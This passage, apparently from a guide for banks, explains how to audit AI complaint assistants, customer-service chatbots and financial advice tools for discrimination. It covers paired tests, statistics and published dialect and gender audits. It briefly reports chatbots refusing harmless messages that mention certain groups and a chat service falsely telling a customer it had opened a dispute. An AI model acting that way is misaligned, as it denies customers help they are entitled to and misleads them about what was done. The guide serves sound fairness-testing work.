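The models had to pick the statement that most people would consider typical, so choosing more stereotypes for 1990 may reflect an accurate description of that year rather than worse treatment. Basu and Chakraborty also tried a small lending example, in which three loan applicants had similar finances but different names and places of worship. Claude Haiku always chose Mueller, a Lutheran, when the setting was California in 1970, and Patel, a Hindu, when it was Dearborn in 2024. They call these examples exploratory,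 and because the place and year changed together, their effects can't be separated.

If a bank builds its test pairs from complaints written in 2009 and leaves the dates in, it may measure how the model responds to complaints dated 2009. Both members of a pair need the same date and place, and these should match those in the messages customers send now.

Some changes of wording have little effect on the results. Gaebler and colleagues made four reworded versions of their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back, and the differences between groups barely changed. They changed little even when the researchers moved the job from a racially diverse district in Texas to a mostly White one in West Virginia. A bank can find out how sensitive its own product is to such changes by repeating part of the test with a few variations.

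### What to measure

The best outcome to measure is the one that affects the customer or applicant. For the complaints assistant, that is whether the complaint reaches a specialist. If a hiring tool scores applicants from 1 to 5 and recruiters interview everyone who scores at least 4, the bank should count the applicants who score at least 4.

The choice of cut-off can change a test's conclusion, so it is safer to make it before seeing the results. In GPT-3.5's ratings of the real Texas applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones with a cut-off of 5, less often with a cut-off of 4 and about equally often with a cut-off of 3. All of these estimates were uncertain, but a careless or dishonest tester could have reported any of the three as the finding.

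When a product's answers vary between runs, some researchers run each input several times and keep the majority answer, as Bhargava and colleagues did with three runs. This can hide a real difference in how a bank's customers are treated. Suppose the assistant refers a complaint 90% of the time when it comes from group A and 60% when it comes from group B. The majority answer is usually "refer" for both, although group B's complaints are four times as likely not to be referred. Each customer gets only one run, so the test should count each run separately.

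### Counting the pairs

Suppose the bank puts 2,000 pairs of complaints through the assistant and gets these results.

| | Refers group B's version | Doesn't refer group B's version |
|---|---|---|
| Refers group A's version | 1,100 | 60 |
| Doesn't refer group A's version | 30 | 810 |

The assistant referred 1,160 complaints from group A (58.0%) and 1,130 from group B (56.5%), a gap of 1.5 percentage points. It made the same decision for both members of 1,910 pairs. The decisions differed in the other 90, called discordant pairs, of which 60 favoured group A and 30 favoured group B.

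If the assistant had no lean, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either group, like the toss of a coin. Over n tosses, the difference between heads and tails has an average of 0 and a variance of n. McNemar's test therefore squares the difference and divides it by the number of discordant pairs. It first subtracts 1, a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

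(|60 − 30| − 1)² / (60 + 30) = 841 / 90 = 9.3

If there were no lean, a value above 3.84 would come up about 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A value of 9.3 or more would come up about 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive. With pairs, the gap's standard error (its typical random error) is about 0.5 percentage points. If the bank had sent 2,000 complaints from group A and 2,000 unrelated ones from group B, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points, and the bank could not have distinguished a gap of 1.5 points from noise.

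The result is even clearer for human employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers favoured White applicants for 111 advertisements and African American applicants for 46, and treated the two equally for the other 1,166. The same formula gives 26 for these counts.

### How many pairs are enough

Now suppose the bank had run only 400 pairs and found the same rates, with 12 pairs favouring group A and 6 favouring group B. The gap is still 1.5 percentage points, but the statistic is

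(|12 − 6| − 1)² / 18 = 25 / 18 = 1.4

This is well below 3.84, so the bank could truthfully announce that it had found no significant bias. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.6 points in favour of group B to 3.6 points in favour of group A. The upper end is larger than the gap Bertrand and Mullainathan found among human employers. With 2,000 pairs, the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4 points in favour of group A.

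If the true rates are those in the example, a test with 400 pairs would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time, so a null result would provide almost no evidence of fairness.

The number of pairs a bank needs depends on how many will be discordant, which is hard to know in advance. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, point out that this kind of calculation is not straightforward for matched tests. As the tutorial *Power for McNemar's Test* (2026) explains, pairs with two identical decisions contribute nothing to the test, so a product that nearly always treats both members alike needs more pairs. A standard approximation is

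pairs needed = (1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − d²))² / d²

Here d is the smallest gap the bank wants to detect and q is the share of discordant pairs. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. For d = 0.015 and q = 0.045, as in the example, the bank needs about 1,570 pairs. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many pairs.

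Random variation in the answers also raises the number of pairs needed. If 15% of pairs were discordant and the gap stayed at 1.5 points, the bank would need about 5,200 pairs. It can estimate q, the share of discordant pairs, with a small pilot. It can also send some complaints twice unchanged to see how many discordant pairs come from randomness alone.

### Pairs that aren't independent

McNemar's test assumes that each pair is independent evidence. Suppose the bank made its 2,000 pairs from only 200 complaints, using ten pairs of names for each. If the assistant responds oddly to one complaint, it may do so in all ten pairs, and the test would count that as ten separate findings.

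A rough correction divides the statistic by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of pairs made from each complaint and r measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the bank divides 9.3 by 1.9 and gets 4.9, which is still significant. With r = 0.3, it divides by 3.7 and gets 2.5, which isn't.

Statisticians call this problem clustering. Gaebler and colleagues treated all versions of one real application as a cluster when they calculated their margins of error. Bhargava and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of whole scenarios and measured how much their results varied between samples. The easiest remedy for a bank is to use more complaints and fewer versions of each.

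### Many comparisons

A bank will usually want to test several groups, cues and products. If it runs 20 independent tests on a system with no bias, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result needs a probability below 0.25% instead of 5%. The example with 2,000 pairs would just pass, at about 0.22%. This correction misses many real differences when there are a lot of tests.

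Kline and colleagues used a less strict method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. To find which of the 108 companies they studied discriminated against Black applicants, they set the limit at 5% and flagged 23 companies, of which they expected at least 22 to be real cases. A bank with dozens of chatbots and hiring tools could use the same method to decide which to investigate first.

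No statistical correction helps if a bank runs many tests and reports only the ones it likes. Kline and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan. A bank should at least write down its groups, cues, outcome and number of pairs before it sees any results.

### Could the test have found bias?

A test can fail to find bias because the product is fair or because the test is broken. A few checks help to separate the two.

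The bank should first check whether the cue signals the intended group. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people didn't take them for African American names. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers agreed with the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues found far lower rates for names, probably because they used only first names and let the model answer "unknown". A low rate is a reason to add a stronger cue, but it doesn't prove that the weaker one has no effect, since OLMo 2 reacted to dialect without recognising it.

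The outcome also has to be able to change. If the assistant refers every complaint to a specialist, no pair can be discordant, however many pairs the bank tests. The bank can check this by making some complaints much more serious and seeing whether referrals rise. Bertrand and Mullainathan's stronger résumés served a similar purpose. They raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African American names, a rise that could be due to chance. This also suggested that employers gave Black applicants less credit for being better qualified.

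Finally, the bank could check the test by telling a copy of the assistant to be slightly stricter with group B and running the whole test on that copy. If the test doesn't detect this planted bias, the bank shouldn't trust it to detect a natural one. The bank can conclude less from a successful detection, because the instruction may create a much larger gap than the one the bank is worried about.

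Even a sensitive test can detect only discrimination based on the cues it includes. A hiring tool that never receives names would pass a test based on names, but proxies could still affect its scores. When Gaebler and colleagues removed the obvious cues from the Texas applications, language models could still infer the applicants' race and gender accurately. A bank therefore also needs to compare outcomes for its real customers and applicants by group, even though that comparison is less precise.

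## Testing a customer-service chatbot

To find out whether its chatbot discriminates, a bank has to check whether customers with the same problem get equally good help. The chatbot mostly answers questions, so there are no approvals or rejections to count. The best published template for such a test is an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, which made more mistakes when questions were asked in certain dialects of English. Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of a live bank chatbot.

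### What worse service looks like

The most basic failure is misunderstanding the customer's question. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reviewed how banks use chatbots and what customers complain about. Its report *Chatbots in consumer finance* warns that some chatbots recognise that a customer is disputing a charge only if she uses particular words or syntax. If she words it differently, she may get a link to a help page while the charge stays on her account.

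Wrong answers can do more damage because customers act on them. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a payment will clear in time, the customer pays a fee.

A chatbot can also refuse to answer harmless messages that mention certain groups, because its guardrails may flag them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that stating an identity raised refusal rates for Black users in two open-weight models.

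A chatbot's tone can also vary with the customer's variety of English. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had native speakers judge the replies. They rated replies to the non-standard varieties about 15% more condescending than replies to the standard ones. Both models are old, but a bank's chatbot could still be condescending, for example by explaining what a debit card is to someone who only asked how to replace one.

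Finally, some customers take longer to reach a person. One told the CFPB that a payment was due that day and the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles", so a late fee was coming. Being kept with the chatbot is probably a disadvantage in itself. In British research by the Lending Standards Board, 74% of customers who chatted with staff felt that their circumstances were understood, against 35% of those who used a chatbot, according to Financial Reporter's *Chatbot services failing to pick up on signs of financial distress*. (Some of that gap may exist because the two channels attract different customers and problems.)

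### The audit of Rufus

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) started with 30 questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. The questions included "Where is my order?" and "Is this jacket machine washable?"

A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. It applies grammatical rules from a database in which linguists recorded 235 features across 51 varieties of English. The more common a feature is in a dialect, the more likely the program is to insert it. Including the standard American original, each question had six versions.

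The researchers then made each version less tidy in three steps. They put it in lower case, removed the punctuation, and added typing errors such as doubled or swapped letters. Including the tidy version, this gave four levels of tidiness and a total of 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts.

They typed all 720 questions into the Amazon app by hand, clearing the chat history each time. For questions about a particular product, they opened the chat on that product's page. Rufus gave the same answer when they repeated a question, so they asked each one only once. They recorded two kinds of failure. A reply was "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it had no access to the information, and "incorrect" if it stated something false or, for a product question, failed to point to the relevant text on the page.

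Rufus gave incorrect replies significantly more often to African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to standard American English. It also gave unsure replies significantly more often to Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors made its replies worse, and Singaporean English with typing errors drew more incorrect replies than standard English with typing errors.

The results for Appalachian and Chicano English were not significant. For Chicano English, this is weak evidence of equal service, because the database lists few features of that dialect and many of the "Chicano" prompts were therefore identical to the standard ones.

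Much of the problem came from leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). When product questions included the verb, Rufus got 6% wrong (6 of 108 prompts). Without the verb, it got 69% wrong (25 of 36) because it searched for other products instead of answering. A developer can fix a specific fault like this more easily than a general tendency to serve some people worse.

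The 69% might change a lot with other questions, because the audit included only six questions about particular products, and its 36 prompts are probably nine sentences, each typed in four ways. The difference is still too large to dismiss for that reason.

Harvey and colleagues also built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from the real one. More than 90% of the time, the imitation and Rufus matched on whether their answers expressed uncertainty, but two chatbots that usually give confident answers would match most of the time anyway. The imitation had no product data, so the researchers couldn't check whether its answers were correct. A consumer group without access to a bank's system might try this approach, but the bank has no reason to.

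### From a shop to a bank

A bank can copy almost the entire design of the Rufus audit. Its test should include questions that leave out the verb "is", such as "My card blocked?", since their meaning is still clear.

The audit's error rates don't carry over to a bank's chatbot. Rufus runs on Amazon's own model, and its typical mistake was to start a product search, which a bank's chatbot may not be able to do. A shopper can also check a bad answer about a jacket by reading the label, but a bank customer has a harder time finding out whether the bank really opened a dispute. Finally, the audit used single questions, whereas resolving a problem at a bank often takes several messages and some action on an account.

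In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had real people do customer-service tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent can act as well as talk, in this case by changing a shop's records. A task succeeded only if the final records were exactly right and the customer got all the information they requested.

White speakers of standard American English succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, and Black speakers of African American English in 39.4%. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate is based on only 22 people. The overall gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria succeeded slightly less often than young speakers of standard American English, but chance could explain those differences.

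GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current agents should succeed more often overall. It's also unclear how much of the gap came from dialect, because participants wrote in their own words and some may have given less detail or stopped sooner. A paired test can separate dialect from these other differences.

Other features of a message can matter more than dialect. *Lost in the Request* (2026) measured how the wording of requests affects agents that handle email and similar office tasks. In one set of tasks, Indian English lowered the success rate by 14.7 percentage points, but indirect phrasing lowered it by 22.4 points. So a customer who writes "I was wondering if something might be wrong with my card" may get worse help than one who writes "Block my card". The dialect and standard versions of a test message therefore have to be equally direct.

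### German dialects

These problems also occur in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues cite research finding that more than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect. They tested GPT-5 Mini and nine open models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. They used 350 passages from dialect editions of Wikipedia, each paired with a standard German translation that a native speaker had checked.

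Bui and colleagues based one task on the test in which GPT-4 assigned discussions to Julia and Ben. They gave a model two passages by different writers, one in dialect and one in standard German, and asked it to recommend, for instance, which writer should visit a job-fair stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers. Each stereotyped choice counted as +1 and each opposite choice as −1. GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 for choices about education, which means it made the stereotyped choice about 19 times out of 20.

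In a second task, the models assigned adjectives to the two writers. To check whether the models were simply biased against messy text, the researchers put random errors into about half the words of the standard passages. For five of the six traits tested, every model showed a stronger bias against the dialect than against the text with errors.

The models usually showed even more bias when the prompt said that a writer used a dialect than when they read the dialect itself. In the recommendations, the two cues differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming the dialect produced more bias in 88% of those. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse when they named African Americans in a prompt. Bui and colleagues suggest that developers have worked on racism and sexism but overlooked dialect. If they're right, a bank that adds a note such as "customer writes in Bavarian dialect" to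 help its chatbot could make the replies worse.

In the study, the models had to assign one writer to each option, which doesn't measure how they would serve customers. A chatbot deals with one customer at a time and has no reason to guess whether she is a farmworker. The results are a good reason to test a German bank's chatbot, but they don't show what the test will find.

### Voice lines

When a customer phones, speech recognition software usually turns her words into text before a language model responds. The standard measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and her colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

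Speech recognition has improved since then, so a bank shouldn't apply those rates to a current product. It should also consider more than the word error rate, because one wrong word can reverse a customer's meaning. If the software transcribes "I didn't make that payment" as "I did make that payment", it gets only one word wrong, but the transcript no longer shows that the customer disputes the payment.

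A bank can find the cause of a failed call by having a person transcribe the recording, then sending the chatbot both that transcript and the automatic one. If the chatbot solves the problem only with the human transcript, the speech recognition was at fault. If it fails with both, the fault is elsewhere. The recordings should come from actual speakers of the dialect, over an ordinary phone line.

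### What is known about live bank chatbots

The CFPB's report is the most relevant work by a regulator. It warns that chatbots trained on a limited number of dialects can be hard to use for people with limited English. But it relies on complaints and a market review, so it doesn't measure how much more often chatbots fail those customers. Complaints may understate the problem, since people who struggle to use a chatbot in English may not file a complaint in English either.

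Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, published a review of AI in retail finance in 2026. None of its seven main recommendations is about comparing how well chatbots serve different groups. The FCA plans to publish examples of good and poor practice with AI later in the year.

Kindlee, a company that sells chatbot audits, has done the closest thing to an audit. It held 98 conversations with the chatbots of nine financial firms, including HSBC and Santander, while posing as six invented customers. According to The Canary's *Bank AI chatbots are failing disabled, immigrant and older users* (2026), 82.7% of the conversations with vulnerable customers ended in severe or critical failures. In one, a chatbot told an elderly customer to log into online banking after she had said she had no digital access.

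That reply is plainly bad, but the 82.7% failure rate doesn't show discrimination, because The Canary gives no rate for other customers with the same problems. The chatbots may serve all customers badly. The sample is also small, with fewer than two conversations per invented customer at each firm, and Kindlee used its own scoring system.

A chatbot may work badly for everyone, and a paired test can't detect discrimination in a task that the chatbot never completes for anyone. BehindLogin, a research firm, observed customers using chatbots inside the apps of 20 providers. In *New Benchmark Finds Banking Chatbots Falling Short*, Turner reported that only seven of the chatbots could reliably interpret natural language and only six could complete tasks on an account.

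Some evidence suggests that these failures affect some customers more than others. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* reports a British survey in which vulnerable customers were more than three times as likely as others to leave a banking or payment task unfinished because a digital or AI tool didn't work for them. The survey covers many tools besides chatbots, and the two groups may have had different problems.

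### A test plan for a bank

A bank could start with four common problems and decide in advance what counts as solving each one.

| Problem | Solved if | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed charge | The bank's system shows an open dispute about the right transaction | The chatbot repeats the details of the charge |
| Lost card | The chatbot blocks the right card and orders a new one | The customer gets a page about choosing a card |
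| Payment difficulty | The customer gets a repayment option or reaches the specialist team before the due date | The chatbot restates the amount due |
| Complaint | The bank registers a complaint and gives the customer a reference | The chatbot apologises and ends the chat |

The bank then writes 200 situations for each problem, with different shops, amounts and dates. It writes each situation in standard English, in a dialect that many of its customers speak, and in second-language English. Adding typing errors to a copy of each makes six versions, or 4,800 conversations in all. The errors should be equally frequent in all three copies. Typing errors are also worth testing because some customers make more of them due to a disability.

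Speakers of the dialect should write the dialect versions. The bank can show them the facts of a situation and ask how they would tell the bank about it. People who speak English as a second language should likewise write the second-language versions, because their difficulties with English are hard to invent. A French speaker might write that she wants to make a "reclamation", because *réclamation* is French for a complaint.

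Someone then rewrites each message in standard English, changing only the grammar and vocabulary. This is easy to get wrong. Harvey and colleagues found that the translators of the tweets used by Hofmann and colleagues had also tidied the punctuation and removed many swear words. A model might therefore judge the original writer more harshly because of the swearing rather than the dialect. This probably doesn't explain Hofmann and colleagues' whole finding, since untranslated tweets gave similar results.

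If the bank can't recruit enough writers, it could use a rule-based program like Multi-VALUE and have speakers of the dialect check the results. Harvey and colleagues advise against using a language model for this because language models exaggerate dialects.

For the large test, scripts with fixed follow-up messages are safer than having a language model play the customer for the whole conversation. Seshadri and colleagues compared such simulated customers with real ones on the same tasks. Averaged across levels of difficulty, the success rate with simulated customers differed from the rate with real ones by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American English. Simulated customers would therefore be less reliable for speakers of African American English, the group the bank is most worried about. The bank can also add a smaller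 test with real people.

For each conversation, the bank should record four things.

- **Correct resolution.** The bank should check its own records and not rely on what the chatbot wrote. One customer told the CFPB that a bank's chat service had promised to open a dispute, but a week later there was no dispute.
- **Refusal.** This includes guardrail messages and replies like "I can't help with that". Refusing to reveal another person's balance is correct, so the count should cover only requests the chatbot ought to handle.
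- **Tone.** Speakers of the dialect should rate the replies without knowing which version of the message each one answered. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had speakers of African American English rate chatbots on qualities such as comprehension, warmth and trustworthiness, which would suit a bank too. Text chatbots that wrote in the dialect themselves often did worse than those that used standard English, so imitating the customer is not an easy way to improve tone.
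- **Transfer to staff.** The bank should count the messages and minutes it takes to reach the right team. A higher transfer rate for one group could mean better service or worse, depending on how long the wait is and whether staff solve the problem.

With 800 situations, the bank can compare dialect with standard English in 800 pairs without typing errors. If the outcome differs within 15% of the pairs, the bank has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of four percentage points. For disputed charges alone it has only 200 pairs, and the gap would have to be about eight points for the same chance of detection.

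### From misunderstood messages to unsolved problems

A small difference in how often a chatbot misunderstands a message can become a large difference in how many customers go without help. Suppose settling a disputed charge takes four messages, and a customer whose message fails rephrases it once. If the second attempt also fails, she is stuck and tries to reach a person. The share of customers left without a solution is then

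(1 − (1 − e × r)⁴) × (1 − t)

Here e is the chance that the chatbot misunderstands a message, r is the chance that it also misunderstands the rephrased one, and t is the share of stuck customers whose problem staff solve. With invented figures for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the first attempt (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Also misunderstands the second (r) | 20% | 60% |
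| Customers who get stuck | 3.9% | 21.9% |
| Left without a solution, if staff help 70% of them | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The error rate per message is twice as high for group B, but the share left without a solution is more than five times as high. Most of the difference comes from the second attempt, because someone who leaves out "is" the first time will probably leave it out again, so rephrasing helps her less. If r were 20% for both groups, only 2.3% of group B would be left without a solution.

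The handoff to staff can widen the gap further. If staff help only half of group B's stuck customers, perhaps because more of them give up in the queue, the share of group B left without a solution rises to 11.0%. A test that sent each message once, with no follow-up, would have found only the difference between 5% and 10%.

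## Testing assistants that advise on savings, investments and loans

Financial advice is harder to test than customer service because it often has no single right answer. Two customers with the same savings may want different things, so different advice is not always unfair. A bank has to measure what its assistant recommends to each group, such as the share of savings to put in stocks, and then find out why the recommendations differ. Recent models advise women to put slightly less in stocks than men, and part of that difference remains when only the stated gender changes. For loans, the best-known audit found much larger gaps between Black and White applicants, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024.

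### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write to a language model for financial advice. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest their savings. The researchers removed prompts that seemed AI-written or too vague, which left prompts from 952 people.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow the model's advice every year from the age of 22. The program picks a prompt written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the age, income and savings in it with the simulated person's. In one example, the simulated person is 26, earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved, and the prompt comes from a 25-year-old who struggles to spend money and wants to go out more.

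GPT-5.2's written advice is to keep three to six months of expenses as an emergency fund and invest perhaps 15% to 25% of each pay cheque. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts this advice into dollar amounts: $44,378 to spend, $5,400 to add to bonds and $12,445 to add to diversified stock funds. The program then draws random investment returns and changes in pay or employment, after which the person turns 27 and gets a new prompt.

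The researchers ran the simulation once with only men's prompts and once with only women's, with the same pay, job losses and market returns both times. With women's prompts, people had an average of $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60. They saved almost the same amount, but the stock share the model recommended was 2.94 percentage points lower on average.

A gap that small matters because it lasts for decades. If stocks earn five percentage points a year more than bonds, holding 2.94 points less in stocks lowers the yearly return by about 0.15 points (0.0294 × 5). After 25 years, the investment is worth roughly 3.5% less than it would have been.

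Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth, a larger difference than the one for gender. This was mainly because the model advised them to save less. Prompts from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to 4.1% less, mainly because the recommended share of stocks was lower.

All of these figures assume that people follow the advice exactly and that stocks do about as well as they have in the past. Holding more stock is also riskier, so the group advised to hold less didn't necessarily get worse advice.

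### What people ask and what the model adds

The gap between men's and women's prompts could come from the questions or from the model. To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and put either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the start, at random. Many of the women's prompts therefore carried a man's label, and the reverse. They then estimated

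change in stock share = D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + S × (the label says "woman") + an adjustment for age, income and employment

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. D measures the effect of what women write, with the label held fixed, while S measures the effect of the label, with the text held fixed. The researchers repeated this with labels for race. The results are in percentage points of savings held in diversified stock funds.

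| Comparison | Effect of who wrote the prompt (D) | Effect of the label (S) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −1.50 |
| Black people against White people | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Asian people against White people | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.81 |

About two thirds of the gender gap came from what people wrote and one third from the label. This split applies to a single year's advice about stock funds. It doesn't apply to the $60,000 women lost in the lifetime simulation, because that simulation used the original prompts, without labels.

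Neither the label "Black" nor the label "Asian" had an effect distinguishable from zero. For Black customers, the margin of error clearly excludes an effect as large as the one for gender, but for Asian customers it does so only narrowly. Choukhmane and colleagues note that the result may not hold when race is implied by cues such as names or dialect.

The gender label also affects advice from models other than GPT-5.2. In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) gave 33 models from five companies prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds, which hold stocks. The gap persisted across companies and older and newer models, but shrank when the prompt contained more information about the investor. That may be why the label had a smaller effect with the prompts from the American survey,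 which real people had filled with details about their lives.

Results for race are less consistent across chatbots. Chatterjee, Cude and Nicolini tested seven of them in August 2025, as Quartz (2026) reported. Some gave the same recommendations regardless of the stated race and gender. DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for a household led by an African American man and 30% for households led by a White man or a White woman. Meta AI, by contrast, recommended the most stock to the African American man.

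When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the recommended stock share typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the standard deviation). A gap of 45 points is much larger than this variation, but a bank that found such a gap in its own assistant's advice should still repeat the prompts.

### Discrimination or responsiveness?

The label effect is the easier part to judge, because the model gave different advice to people who had written exactly the same thing. An assistant doesn't need to rely on a group average to advise a woman, even if women are on average more cautious with money or their jobs carry different risks. It can ask her how she would feel about losing a fifth of her savings.

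The effect of what people write is harder to test. Men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often in their prompts, while women more often mentioned debt, credit unions and certificates of deposit, which are savings accounts with a fixed term. A bank should want its assistant to give different advice when the questions differ. If a customer asks where to find a good certificate of deposit, a list of stock funds doesn't answer her question.

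Still, not all of the two thirds should be called responsiveness, because a question often reflects what a person knows rather than what she wants. Someone who asks only about savings accounts may have 30 years until retirement and have never heard of an index fund. A good human adviser would ask how long she could leave the money alone. An assistant that only follows the wording of each question will give its best advice to customers who already know what to ask, which is consistent with the result for financial literacy.

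The model might also guess the writer's gender from the text and respond to the guess. A label such as "I am a man" should reduce this effect, but may not eliminate it when the rest of the prompt reads as if a woman wrote it. In that case, part of the measured effect of the question is an effect of gender.

Whether the difference in advice is discriminatory depends on what differs between the prompts. If women state different goals from men and get different advice, the assistant is mostly working as it should. If they state the same income, debts, goals and attitude to risk as men, but in different words, and are still advised to hold less stock, the result is much closer to discrimination. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two cases, but a bank can do so in its own test.

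Human advisers, who are often the alternative to a chatbot, may not be neutral either. *Gender differences in financial advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) used minutes from about 27,000 real meetings between advisers and clients. The advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women than to men, even at the same level of risk, and gave women a rebate on the upfront fee less often. A test that looked only at the share of stocks would have missed this, so a bank should also record the cost of any product its assistant recommends. General chatbots do name products; GPT-5.2, for example, mentioned funds from the investment company Vanguard in 7% of its replies to the American survey.

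### The Indian audit

Audits of financial advice can produce much larger gaps if they let the model estimate each customer's wealth. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to invented Indian customers. The request for advice was always the same, while details such as gender, age, education, employment, caste and district varied. For each customer, the model wrote advice and estimated the customer's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice.

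In the simplest version, men ended up with 46.8% more than women. The table gives the average sum of wealth, income and savings in thousands of rupees.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 99.3 |
| After the advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 123.3 |
| Gain | 98.2 | 122.2 | 24.0 |

Four fifths of the final gap existed before the advice. The prompts did not state how much money the customers had, so GPT-4o made up the amounts and gave the men more. Relative to their starting amounts, the women gained more than the men (59% against 46%). The 46.8% therefore mostly reflects the larger amounts the men started with. That difference would matter if a bank's assistant had to guess a customer's balance, but the bank already has that information.

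A few very rich imaginary customers also raise the averages. The median man ended up with 120,000 rupees, 20% more than the median woman's 100,000.

The version that named one of 777 districts is better evidence about the advice itself because women and men started with nearly the same amounts, 23,000 and 23,600 rupees. The men's average gain was still 10% larger. Mahajan concludes that the model relies less on gender when it knows where someone lives. That may be true, but the profiles in this version all had the same age, while those in the other versions ranged from 18 to 70. GPT-4o assigned 70-year-olds about 50 times the wealth of 25-year-olds, and the gender gap was especially large at 70. Leaving out older customers could explain much of the drop in the gender gap.

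The results for caste have the same weakness. India's official categories include Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, all historically disadvantaged, and a General category for everyone else. Customers from Scheduled Castes ended up with 114,000 rupees less than General customers, but a smaller gain after the advice accounted for only 26,500 rupees of that gap. The figures for Scheduled Tribes were almost the same, and those for Other Backward Classes were 72,600 and 15,600 rupees. When the prompt left out caste, the model's estimates were close to those for General customers.

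Mahajan also compared the wording of the advice. Women more often got suggestions about emergency funds, self-help groups, work from home and basic financial literacy, while men more often got suggestions about investing, starting a business, professional networking and property. Another language model made these comparisons, and 97% of its judgements matched human judgements in a check of 200 cases.

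A keyword count found little difference in topics, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding, because the count treats the word "business" the same in advice to sew clothes at home and in advice to open a factory. However, a model told to look for bias in two replies may find it in random differences. A stronger test would also give the model pairs of replies to the same customer, to measure how often it reports bias where there can't be any.

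The audit tested GPT-4o, an old model, so it is weak evidence of how current models would advise Indian customers. It still shows banks that a test has to state the customer's income and savings, because otherwise the results will mix the model's advice with its assumptions about the customer's finances.

Marketing text can also differ by group. For *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 16 groups and 100 for people in general. One slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!", and one for women began "Savings made beautiful." The slogans for women, young people and people with low incomes or less education differed most from the general ones. Some difference was inevitable because each prompt told the model to target a group. The result doesn't show that ChatGPT would write differently to a customer just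 because their file included their gender, but banks should still review such slogans before publishing them.

### Mortgage applications with a stated race

Some banks may want an assistant to read loan applications and suggest a decision to staff. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested how models would do this. The researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022, varying the applicant's race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They kept the rest of the application the same, including income, debts and the value of the home. GPT-4 Turbo had to recommend approval or refusal and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

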